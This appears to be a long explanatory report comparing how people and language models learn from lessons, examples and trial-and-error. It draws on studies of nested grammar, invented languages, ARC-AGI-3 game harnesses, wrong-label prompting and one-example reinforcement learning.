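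The INTERACT quiz tests knowledge of a document, and in most of the correction experiments above the model retried the problem it had just got wrong. Neither shows whether a model can apply a correction to a new problem, as people must in a posttest with new items. *Show or Tell?* (2025) comes closer to testing this, using models with 4 to 32 billion weights and tasks that combine several symbolic rules. A teacher described the task, and the model attempted it, asked questions and received feedback. Reminding the model of the rules it had broken improved its performance on other problems, even though the reminders neither identified nor corrected the error. With this feedback, interactive teaching often worked better than solved examples, especially for the more capable models. Reminders may carry over well because the same rules apply to the next problem, while the correction of a single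 error may not apply there.

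## Who gains more when people and models get the same teaching?

People and models seldom get the same teaching in experiments, and matching it more closely can reverse the result. People had seemed better than language models at understanding clauses nested inside other clauses, but the people had practised on 40 trials with feedback, while the models had seen no examples. In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Lampinen (2024) gave a model two example sentences, and it made fewer errors than the people on every version of the task.

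Researchers comparing people with models have rarely tested the people before teaching them, so most results show only how well learners performed afterward. Only some allow an estimate of how much they improved.

### Forty practice trials against none

The models' task was to choose the verb partway through a sentence like this one:

> The dogs that the girl near the fences (feed / feeds) are asleep.

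The girl does the feeding, so the answer is "feeds". The sentence is hard because the other two nouns are plural, and one is right next to the verb. Lakretz and colleagues had found that both people and models made many errors on this pattern. Some models did worse than chance, which is 50% with two options.

Lampinen repeated the test with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. Without examples, it also scored below chance on two of the hardest patterns. He then added two correct sentences to the prompt, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy." These were structurally simpler than the test sentences and used different words, but with them Chinchilla outperformed the people on every pattern. With eight examples, its error rate fell below 10% on every pattern. A version with 7 billion weights also outperformed the people after seeing the same examples.

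The examples probably taught Chinchilla little about nesting, because it also did much better than the people on the hardest pattern after seeing eight sentences with no nested clauses. Lampinen's explanation is that a model trained on internet text has learned to continue jokes and hurried forum comments in addition to careful prose, so a few correct sentences make it more likely to continue with correct grammar, whereas people in a laboratory already know that the experimenter wants correct answers.

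Lampinen also reanalysed the answers of the 55 people who completed the original experiment. The first time they saw the hardest patterns after training, they were not clearly better than chance. They seemed to improve on the pattern above with practice, but each person saw it only five times, and the trend could be due to chance (p = 0.063). Since everyone had the training, there is no way to tell how much it helped.

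The comparison is still not exact. The people read Italian and could report an error at any point up to the end of the sentence, while the model read English and had to choose at the verb. Chinchilla also dates from 2022, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. With newer models too, a gap in scores may come from practice if only the people have practised. Lampinen lists several other studies with this problem, but also describes one case where matching the conditions more closely only partly removed the gap. Examples helped models reason about which properties a thing inherits from its category, but the models remained less reliable than people when the question contained distractions.

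### When the instructions are wrong

A learner can also score well after a lesson without having used it. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested this by giving people and models irrelevant or misleading instructions. If the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, an irrelevant instruction might be a line from a recipe, and a misleading one might ask whether the two sentences have the same number of words.

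People and models both did well with irrelevant instructions. Earlier researchers had taken such success by models as evidence that models do not understand instructions, but people can evidently work out a task from its materials too. When the instructions were misleading, people followed them and the models did not.

The people would score lower here under ordinary marking because they answered a different question from the one being marked, but their answers show that the instruction changed what they did. A high score after a good lesson doesn't show this by itself, since the learner may have ignored the lesson, as the stronger models apparently did with Cheng and colleagues' worked examples. An experimenter can check by teaching some learners a different rule and seeing whether their answers follow it. Webson and colleagues tested models from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may follow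 misleading instructions more closely.

### The smallest set of examples that teaches a concept

Computer scientists formally measure how much teaching a concept needs by its teaching dimension, the smallest number of examples that lets a learner distinguish the concept from every alternative.

Suppose a learner knows that a rule picks out either the even numbers, the odd numbers or the multiples of 4, and the teacher wants to teach "multiples of 4". The example "4 belongs" rules out the odd numbers and "6 does not belong" rules out the even numbers, which leaves only the multiples of 4. No single example is enough. Every multiple of 4 is also even, so showing that one belongs doesn't rule out the even numbers. Any other number is either even or odd, so showing that it doesn't belong rules out only one of the two alternatives. The teaching dimension of "multiples of 4" is therefore 2. For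 "odd numbers" it is 1, because "3 belongs" is enough.

This number describes the concept and assumes an ideal learner who knows all the alternatives and never makes a mistake, whereas teachability describes a real learner. Researchers can connect the two by giving real learners the smallest sufficient set of examples and counting how many more they need.

Jaimovitch-López, Castellano-Falcón and colleagues, in *Think Big, Teach Small* (2021), did this with eight rules for turning one string of 0s and 1s into another. They measured the size of a set by the total length of its examples, because a long example can contain more information than a short one. They also assumed an ideal learner that always picks the shortest program, in a tiny programming language, that is consistent with the examples. The teacher has to rule out only the shorter programs, and one to three examples were enough for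 each rule.

One rule was to print 011 if the input starts with 0 and 1 if it starts with 1. The smallest set had one example, 0 → 011. That is enough for the ideal learner, but a person might reasonably guess that the rule is to add 11 to the end. Two further examples, 10 → 1 and 001 → 011, rule out that guess. The learner then has to predict the output for inputs such as 100 (the answer is 1).

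The learners were 30 unpaid volunteers, GPT-2, four sizes of GPT-3, and two programs, Louise and MagicHaskeller, that search for a rule to fit the examples. For each rule, they all answered the same five test questions three times, first after the smallest set of examples, then after two more, and again after another three. The largest GPT-3 had the highest average accuracy at every stage, followed by Louise. People and GPT-2 came next with similar scores, and MagicHaskeller did worst. Every learner improved with more examples, and the smallest set was rarely enough for any of them. GPT-3's pattern of right and wrong answers was among the closest to the people's.

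GPT-3's lead may be partly due to the test conditions. Jaimovitch-López and colleagues tried many prompt layouts for the GPT models and used the best ones, while the volunteers had a long questionnaire and no pay. The comparison also used only eight rules, which is a small sample. On 300 rules that only models attempted, the largest GPT-3 averaged 18% correct with the smallest sets of examples, 31% with two more examples and 43% with all five. With all the examples, it got 75% right on the simplest rules and 22% on the most complex.

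The volunteers could often explain the simpler rules correctly in words, but the researchers found no prompt that made GPT-3 do so.

### Learners that misread the examples

*Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) extends the theory from ideal learners to those that, like people and models, can misjudge whether an example fits a rule. Suppose a teacher wants to teach "numbers ending in 7" and needs to rule out "prime numbers". The example "27 belongs" should work because 27 is 3 × 9, but a learner may mistake 27 for a prime. "13 does not belong" is safer, since hardly anyone doubts that 13 is prime.

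They tested the idea on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, set to minimal reasoning. First they measured how often it made mistakes about whether 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 divide each number up to 1,000. Then they showed it a number divisible by exactly one of the five and asked which one. For numbers it had rarely made mistakes about, its error rate was below 10% and often zero. For carelessly chosen numbers, the error rate could exceed 50% and sometimes reached 100%.

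Both tasks consist mainly of division, so some link between their error rates is unsurprising. The link was weaker when the model had to combine a number that fitted the rule with one that did not. Stronger models made almost no mistakes about these divisors, so the choice of example should matter much less for them.

The experiment included no people, but the theory implies that the same examples can help one learner more than another. For a person learning "multiples of 7", 707 is a better example than 623, because it is obviously 700 + 7. A teacher would have to test a model to find out which examples it handles reliably.

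### A grammar book for an invented language

Invented languages let researchers give people and models the same unfamiliar material. In *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) created a language called Camlang, with a grammar book and a dictionary of 1,511 entries. They translated 47 multiple-choice questions into Camlang. The questions need only everyday knowledge, such as how a cat could get to another continent, so a learner who can read them should find them easy to answer.

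One question asks what a child who wants to survive needs to do, and the right answer is *e ghöt*, "he needs to eat". The dictionary doesn't list *ghöt*, because the entry for "need" is *xöt*, so the learner has to use the grammar book to work out how the word has changed. GPT-4o searched for the words and couldn't find most of them. It chose *e ghöt* because it looked simple, and so answered correctly without understanding the question.

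The table shows results for four models, which had the whole grammar book and dictionary in their prompts, and for one human participant, a first-year linguistics student at Oxford. The "fully explained" column counts only answers whose written reasoning is correct and complete.

| Learner | English version | Camlang | Camlang, fully explained | Seconds per Camlang question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
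| Linguistics student | 91.5% | 87.2% | 55.3% | 671 |
| GPT-5 | 95.7% | 46.8% | 0% | 102 |
| o3 | 97.9% | 46.8% | 0% | 158 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.1% | 40.4% | 0% | 264 |
| GPT-4o | 89.4% | 21.3% | 0% | 32 |

(The paper's summary credits GPT-5 with 98% in English, but its detailed results give that score to o3.)

The student answered 41 of the 47 questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 22, a gap too large to be explained by luck on particular questions. Each question had six options, so guessing would earn 16.7%, which is a reasonable estimate of what anyone would score without the materials. Measured from that baseline, the student's normalised gain was 0.85 and GPT-5's was 0.36. But one linguistics student cannot represent people in general, and someone who had never heard of grammatical cases might have done much worse.

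The zeros in the table probably understate what the models understood, because a correct answer with a missing step also fails. Under a more lenient standard, which accepts incomplete explanations but not incorrect ones, GPT-5 scored 29.8% and the student 68.1%. GPT-5 apparently used the materials to some extent, but much less reliably than the student.

The student also spent almost nine hours on the 47 questions and could apply what they learned from earlier questions to later ones. Each model received the book and one question at a time, so it could not build on earlier questions. More time did not seem to help the models. When GPT-5 and o3 could search the materials with software tools, they took 475 and 566 seconds per question and scored lower, at 42.6% and 27.7%.

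### Newer models on unfamiliar languages

Liu and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, and the models are from 2025 or earlier. Newer models have done much better on a related test, the International Linguistics Olympiad, where secondary-school students work out the rules of real but little-known languages from examples. *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?* (yongzx, 2025) found that GPT-5 Pro fell short of gold on the 2025 problems.

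A year later, *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the new problems before they were published. Members of the olympiad's jury marked the answers with the same criteria they used for the contestants, without knowing which model had written them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 out of 100 and would have come fourth. The lowest score to win gold was 70, and 14 of the 255 contestants did so, according to the International Linguistics Olympiad's *Bucharest 2026* (2026). Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. A combination of four smaller models with downloadable weights scored 20.3, below the threshold for an honourable mention, even though the researchers picked its best answer to each task.

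The contestants get no rule book, so the examples are the instruction in these problems. Without them, hardly anyone could translate a sentence, so the scores should be close to raw gains. The models might have known something about the languages beforehand, because all five have English Wikipedia articles. But when the researchers removed the languages' names and the background information, Claude Opus 4.8's automatic score fell only from 60.1 to 57.2, well within the margin of error. Across seven models, removing them clearly lowered scores on only one of the five languages.

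These results reverse the Camlang ranking, and the human group was much stronger, since most contestants have qualified through national competitions. They are good evidence that the gap in 2025 was not a permanent limit, but they do not show how the newer models would do on Camlang, which requires applying a long set of written rules.

The jury also noticed that the models tended to explain the parts of a problem one at a time, sometimes with contradictory rules, while students usually built one compact analysis of all the data. Some of this difference arose because the researchers had asked the models to explain each part separately.

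### What "the same teaching" can mean

The same lesson helps less when the learner already knows part of it. In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave models dictionary entries to use while translating from existing invented languages into English. Some of these languages, such as Interlingua, borrow their words, so an English speaker can half-read a phrase like "esseres human nasce libere". Others, such as Kotava, have wholly invented words. The entries raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B by an average of 9.8 points for languages with invented words and 5.1 points for those with borrowed words, on a 100-point scale of overlap with a correct translation. A second model showed a similar but smaller difference, 8.2 points against 6.2.

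A person and a model can start with different knowledge, so a fair comparison tests both before the lesson. Using invented material makes their starting scores more equal, but prior knowledge can still help. The Oxford student had studied linguistics, and the models' training data probably included descriptions of many grammars.

To match people and models on memory, researchers must choose between an open-book and a closed-book test. If the model has the lesson in its prompt throughout the test, people should be able to look at the lesson whenever they want. If people can learn from one test question to the next, the model's context should include the earlier questions, its answers and any feedback. A closed-book test is much harder to match, because a model keeps nothing from a lesson that is no longer in its prompt.

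Pay, boredom and tiredness affect how hard people try. Models do not get bored, but Lampinen's results show that an untaught model can perform badly because nothing in its prompt makes careful answers likely. He recommends giving models examples whenever people get examples or practice. Experimenters can pay people for correct answers and check that they are still trying.

Models read faster than people, so giving both the same text is different from giving both the same amount of time. A person would need roughly half an hour to read the Camlang grammar book, while GPT-5 processed it along with the dictionary and answered a question in under two minutes. A two-minute limit for both would mostly measure how fast the person reads. For most purposes, it is better to give both the same text and enough time, and to report how long each took. Equal time makes sense when speed is part of the question,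 such as when an employer wants to know who can start a new task sooner.

Even identical materials may suit one learner better because of how they were developed. Liu and colleagues revised Camlang's grammar book over three rounds in which four linguistics students used it and exposed its gaps, so it suited another linguistics student well. Jaimovitch-López and colleagues instead chose the prompts that worked best for the GPT models. Lampinen suggests that if researchers have refined the human materials in pilot studies, they may need to refine the model's prompt as well. They should use practice questions that are not in the test, or the model's score will be inflated. Comparing the scores then measures how much each learner can gain from a lesson designed for it. Someone who has to write a single manual for both staff and AI agents would learn more from a comparison that gives both the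 same text.

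## How do people and models compare when they learn only by trying?

By September 2026, the best AI model could work out an unfamiliar video game in fewer moves than a typical person, provided its harness let it keep track of its earlier reasoning and actions. In March, the best model had scored below 1% on the same games.

In trial-and-error experiments, learners have no teacher and learn only from the results of their actions, such as a door opening or a guess turning out to be wrong. Their improvement is the baseline for judging how much a teacher adds.

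### Getting better at Twenty Questions

In Twenty Questions, a player tries to find a secret word by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. In *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 play it with a fixed list of 157 words for things such as animals, fruits and tools. Each model played five games, reviewed them and wrote itself a short strategy, which the researchers put in its prompt for 32 test games. For comparison, they tested the models with no strategy, with a strategy the model had written from the rules before playing, and with a strategy written by a person.

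| Strategy in the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.264 | 0.264 |
| Model's own, from the rules alone | 0.220 | 0.137 | 0.203 |
| Model's own, after five games | 0.256 | 0.281 | 0.275 |
| Written by a person | 0.271 | 0.262 | 0.276 |

A player scores more for finding the word sooner. Under the usual formula for this measure, finding it on question n scores 1 / log₂(n + 1), which is 0.25 for the 15th question. Even an excellent player who halved the list with every question would need about eight questions and score only about 0.32.

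Experience raised the three scores by 5.8%, 6.3% and 4.0% of their starting values. The raw gains are only 0.01 to 0.02, but they are not trivial given how little room there was for improvement. With gains of this size, a player who always found the word would find it one to three questions sooner. Strategies written before playing made every model worse, so the benefit came from the experience and not just from having a plan.

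The last row of the table shows why a teacher's contribution should be measured against this baseline. The human strategy raised GPT-4o's score by 0.029, but the model had gained 0.014 by itself, so the person added only about half of the improvement. DeepSeek-V3 did almost as well with its own strategy as with the human one, and Claude did better with its own. Over 32 games, differences this small could be due to chance.

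Results on the other two tasks were mixed. Experience did not change Claude's score on AIME 2025 mathematics problems, and it lowered the other two models' scores. In a party game where one player has a different secret word and tries to hide it, win rates rose by 10 to 25%, but that was at most one extra win in 32 games.

Wang and colleagues also asked eight people to do the same task as the models. The people improved faster and more steadily than the models, whose progress over 50 games was uneven. Some people therefore learn faster than these models, which all date from 2024, but eight people are too few to establish how fast people usually learn. Suppose a third of people learn a task quickly, as happened with the Sudoku technique. About one in five groups of eight would then include at most one quick learner, and about one in eleven would include at least five, so two careful researchers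 could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same task.

### Practice when every puzzle has a different rule

Practice helps most when what someone learns on one problem applies to the next. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) studied a case where little carries over. They gave 260 people 75 puzzles made of coloured grids, chosen so that their rules overlapped as little as possible. In one puzzle, the solver had to notice that groups of fewer than three connected tiles turn green. People saw a few solved examples, drew their answer, and had up to three attempts with feedback.

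People solved most of the puzzles. Accuracy was about 90% in a supervised group of 40 and 80% in an online group of 220. As the session went on, the online group started drawing their answers sooner, but their accuracy fell slightly. Each person saw the puzzles in a different random order, so harder puzzles at the end cannot explain the fall. Ahn and colleagues suggest that people were getting used to the format without getting better at finding rules.

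Tiredness could have hidden some improvement, since the session lasted up to two hours and a correct answer earned only 10 to 20 cents. Still, the result suggests a limit on the retest effect. People who take a matrix test twice can recognise rules they have already met, because these tests reuse a handful of them. The people in this study could not rely on that. The study included no models, but Wang and colleagues' models may have failed to benefit from earlier mathematics problems for a similar reason.

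### Twelve unfamiliar video games

A game with several levels gives learners more chance to use what they discover. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models with 32 adults who had played simple video games in a brain scanner. Each person played six of the twelve games, and each game had nine levels, with 60 seconds per level. The objects were plain coloured shapes, so a key did not look like a key, and players had to move around to find out what each colour did.

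The models, from the Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek families, received the same information as text. Their earlier moves, results and reasoning stayed in the context, and their weights did not change. They also received a general description of such games and some hints about how to discover the rules, so they were not learning purely by trial and error.

People and most of the models needed a similar number of moves to win a level for the first time. Two systems that learned the games from scratch by changing their weights needed orders of magnitude more experience. But people won 75% of their levels, while the reasoning models won between 11% and 65%.

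That gap makes the similarity in speed less impressive. Time to first win can be measured only on levels that a player wins, so a model that wins only the easier levels can look as quick as a person who also wins the hard ones. The rules for moving on also differed. People went to the next level after a minute, win or lose, but a model had to win twice in a row, so a model that got stuck early never saw the later levels. Botos and colleagues trimmed the human records to resemble the models' rule, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

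People were also better at using what they had learned. Once they had won a level, they typically needed 32 moves to win it again, compared with 45 to 88 for the models. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even when a shorter one had appeared in their reasoning. The larger Qwen models did this less often, and the DeepSeek models almost never did.

A learner can also win without knowing the rule well enough to state it. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested for this with Hero's Journey, a set of text adventures. In one, the player must use a guardian's class and role to work out which weapon defeats it. A ranger might add 2 to the size of the weapon needed and a berserker 1, so a guardian who is both requires a weapon of size 3. The player first reads accounts of earlier adventures that contain enough information to find the rule, then has a limited number of attempts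 to apply it.

Seven people beat the strongest model by an average of 13% on a score that rewards succeeding in few attempts, and by 30% on stating the rule. The wider gap in stating rules resembles the gap between GPT-3 and the volunteers who learned rules for strings of 0s and 1s. But seven people are a weak basis for generalising, and the models included smaller ones such as GPT-5.4-mini, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

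### ARC-AGI-3: games without stated rules or goals

The largest test of learning by trying is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It has 135 games. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper on a harness for playing them, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private games that ARC Prize uses to test companies' models, and 55 are private games for a contest.

At each step, the player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and a set of permitted actions. The player gets no explanation of which shapes are objects, what the actions do or how to win. A player might press a button, notice that a small square has moved, and guess that they control it. Later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones, so understanding the first level helps with the next.

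The score depends on how many actions the player takes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical paper, treats the number of turns needed to solve a new game on first contact as a measure of how efficiently someone acquires a skill. The formula for a completed level is:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1

Here *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* is the human baseline, which *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes as the upper median of the human testers. If the baseline is 20 actions, a model that takes 20 or fewer scores 1, one that takes 40 scores 0.25, and one that takes 200 scores 0.01. An unfinished level scores 0.

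Later levels count for more in a game's total. Suppose a game has three levels with weights of 1, 2 and 3. A model that matches the baseline on the first, takes twice the baseline number of actions on the second and never finishes the third scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 0.25. A model that finished all three levels with twice the baseline number of actions would also score 0.25, so readers cannot tell from a low score how much of the game a model solved.

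The ARC-AGI-3 score measures how many actions a learner needed, including those spent finding out what the game was about. It is not a gain, because there is no pretest. It resembles the hint count in a "cake" format test, which measures how much help a learner needed.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports data from 458 people. Only a person's first run at a game counts, since a second run would partly measure memory. ARC Prize selected games that people could manage. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level.

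The average person would therefore score below 100%. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the official game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The average can be this low even though the baseline comes from the same people, because fast players get no extra credit to offset slow ones. If three people finish a level in 10, 20 and 40 actions, the median is 20 and their scores are 100%, 100% and 25%, which average 75%. Players who give up lower the average further.

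### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The table shows scores on the semi-private games under two harnesses. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
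| Best model at launch | March | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The March and July scores come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues), and the September scores from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize). The last three rows come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results ARC Prize announced on 4 December. ARC Prize's own site supports some of them. Its *Results* page lists 100% for GPT-6.2, along with 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, which came out in late July. The page does not list the harness, but Fable's 97.7% presumably came from a provider adapter, since its standard score was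 81.2%.

With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in two months, a very large improvement that cannot be explained by a change of harness. Many people instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% and concluded that the newer model was more than ten times better. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those two scores came from different harnesses.

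### Why one model can have two scores

In May, when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1%, ARC Prize examined 160 of their runs and found three recurring reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Inspired by that analysis, Bigio and Sanders examined runs by GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that much of its confusion came from the harness.

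They identified two problems with the harness. First, it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. If the model worked out on move 10 that a blue square was a key, its input on move 11 included its earlier moves and some brief notes but not that reasoning, so it might have to work this out again. Second, the harness deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model also lost its early moves.

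OpenAI changed both settings on the public games, keeping the model's reasoning and replacing old messages with a summary (called compaction). GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text, partly because it no longer had to work out the game again on every move. OpenAI has an interest in its models scoring well, but ARC Prize later found a large difference in the same direction in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra.

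Those tests also suggest that keeping a record matters more than thinking for longer. In the standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to the maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. In the adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at all of these settings, and TNW reports that it scored 96.7% with the effort set to "none". At that setting, the model should have little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the adapter's advantage may come from the summaries or from what the model writes openly. Testing each change by itself would settle the question, but neither company published such results.

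A model can also learn a game largely by keeping good notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that learned about each game only through its context and its own files. It tested guesses with short bursts of actions, then recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses, and small reusable programs. It scored 75.6% on the contest's public leaderboard with a model that ran on a single graphics processor without internet access. Frieder credits a combination of many design and training choices, so the notes alone do not explain the score. The contest's winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

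A harness can also direct how a model learns. In Schema, a harness built by Zeng and colleagues, the model writes the game's rules as a program, checks its predictions against what has happened, and plans moves by running the program. The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the same 25 public games with three harnesses.

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's settings (reasoning kept, compaction on) | 38.3% |
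| Schema | 95.4% |

Schema's score is somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80% at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Harness designers also have access to the public games. Still, the increase is so large that the reruns probably don't explain most of it, and the model's weights stayed the same throughout.

Keeping a model's reasoning gives it only what it produced itself, so a higher score still reflects learning by trying. Schema, however, adds a method that people devised, so some of its benefit is more like that of a lesson. The method probably matters less for newer models. ARC Prize found that one of them, GPT-6 Astra, turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning.

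### Which score to compare with people

The provider adapter is the fairer choice for comparing models with people because it gives a model something similar to a player's memory of what they were thinking a moment ago. GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, presumably with the adapter, since it would have been very unlikely to score 62.7% without it. On this measure, it was better than most people at learning these games from scratch.

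The standard harness is more useful for comparing models because every model gets the same software. It may still put some models at a disadvantage. A model trained to rely on its past reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning, which can change the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness, but Astra has the higher score in ARC Prize's results table.

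Both harnesses count actions but not thinking. A model can consider a thousand moves before making one, while a person may find it quicker to press a button and see what happens, and each press counts against them. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. A comparison based on time or money could give a different result from one based on actions.

Several models now score between 97% and 100% on the semi-private games, so these games also leave little room to measure further improvement. ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether models can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

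## Does a short lesson add a skill or bring out one already there?

A short lesson can do either. On familiar tasks such as mathematics, much of models' improvement seems to come from drawing out abilities they already had, which researchers call elicitation. The lesson has to teach something new when a task has invented rules, because the learner could not already have known them.

### What each explanation predicts

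Suppose a model has to label film reviews as positive or negative and gets 60% right. With 16 labelled reviews in its prompt, it gets 90% right. The examples may have taught it to tell positive reviews from negative ones, or it may already have had this ability and the examples only showed it what the task was.

Both explanations fit the gain, but they predict different results when an experimenter changes the lesson or the test. If all the examples have the wrong label, a model that learns from them will start calling good reviews negative, while a model that only needed to know the question will still call them positive. If the rule is invented, such as "answer A if the review mentions a colour, otherwise B", the model can't already know it, so a gain means the model learned the rule.

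A model that could already judge opinions before a short lesson on film reviews should do about as well on restaurant reviews, but one that only picked up a few clues from the film reviews may do worse. After a delay, a person who only needed a reminder the first time should just need another, while someone who learned something new may have forgotten it and need the whole lesson again.

### Examples with the wrong labels

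*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) suggested that examples helped the models of the time mainly by making the question clear. The researchers usually gave models 16 examples of tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Scores fell by 0 to 5 percentage points. Even examples with all wrong labels preserved 92 to 100% of the gain from correctly labelled ones in three of four comparisons.

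Other changes lowered scores more. Scores mostly fell by 3 to 16 points when the researchers replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences. With the usual prompting method, scores fell by 5 to 16 points when they replaced the labels with random English words. The examples evidently helped by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers to choose from.

Later experiments limited this result to smaller models. Wei, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, swapped every label in tasks with two possible answers, so that every example gave the wrong answer. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Since guessing would score 50%, the model must usually have followed the false examples. If it followed them on some questions and answered the rest as before, it followed them on about 84% of all questions.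 The accuracy of the GPT-3 models did not fall below chance.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separately measured how well models recognise a familiar task and how well they learn a new one. To test recognition, they used random labels. To test learning, they used arbitrary labels such as 0 and 1 and gave no description of the task. Scores with random labels were similar for models of all sizes and did not rise with more examples, while scores with arbitrary labels rose with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with arbitrary labels as with the normal ones.

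The evidence on small models is mixed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that they cannot adopt swapped labels, but *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with just over a billion weights adopted them on some tasks.

A model's training, as well as its size, affects how much it follows swapped labels. Wei and colleagues found that Google's PaLM models followed them less after fine-tuning on written instructions. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning models on tasks with arbitrary labels restored their ability to follow swapped labels, although the training included none.

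### One training example

The most striking evidence that a short lesson brings out an existing skill comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes rewarded replies more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, on a single geometry problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, matching its score after training on 1,209 problems.

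A problem about the wind pressure on a sail worked almost as well, raising the score to 72.8%. The untrained model could already do nearly all of it. The last step was to find the cube root of 2,048, and 58% of the model's attempts gave the right answer, 12.7. The answer key had 12.8, so training rewarded a slightly wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues then changed which answer earned the reward. The table gives the best MATH500 score in each case.

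| Rewarded answer to the sail problem | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| 12.8 (the answer key) | 74.8% |
| 12.7 (correct) | 73.4% |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gave it) | 57.0% |
| A huge number that the model never gave | 64.4% |

The model's score rose by 21 points when it was rewarded for the answer 4, though that cannot have taught it much mathematics. With the huge number, the model never earned a reward, but its score still rose by 28 points because the training also encouraged more varied replies.

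Much of the improvement came from finishing answers properly. The untrained model put its final answer in the required box only 60% of the time and often repeated itself until it ran out of space. Rewarding any boxed answer, right or wrong, raised the score to 65.4% and produced about four fifths of the gain from training on the sail problem. The remaining 7 points came from rewarding answers that matched the answer key.

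The sail problem also helped as an example in a prompt. Adding the problem and a model-written solution to the prompt raised a larger Qwen model's score from 51.0% to 75.4%, close to the 79.2% it reached after training on the problem. Four standard examples raised the score only to 59.2%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning ability was "already buried in the base model". Their results support this for most of the gain, but mainly for Qwen models. Training on the sail problem raised a Llama model's score only from 40.8% to 45.8%. The lesson was also long, since the model attempted the problem 1,024 times in each of more than a thousand training steps.

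### Rewards that say nothing about the answer

Researchers still disagree about why such training works. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training rewards, rewarding a Qwen model at random raised its MATH500 score by 21.4 points, while rewarding it for correct answers raised the score by 29.1.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the model had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. It never did so on a newer test. When they trained it on newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards helped reliably. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that uninformative rewards make the model retrieve stored answers, in which case the training brought out remembered answers rather than a skill.

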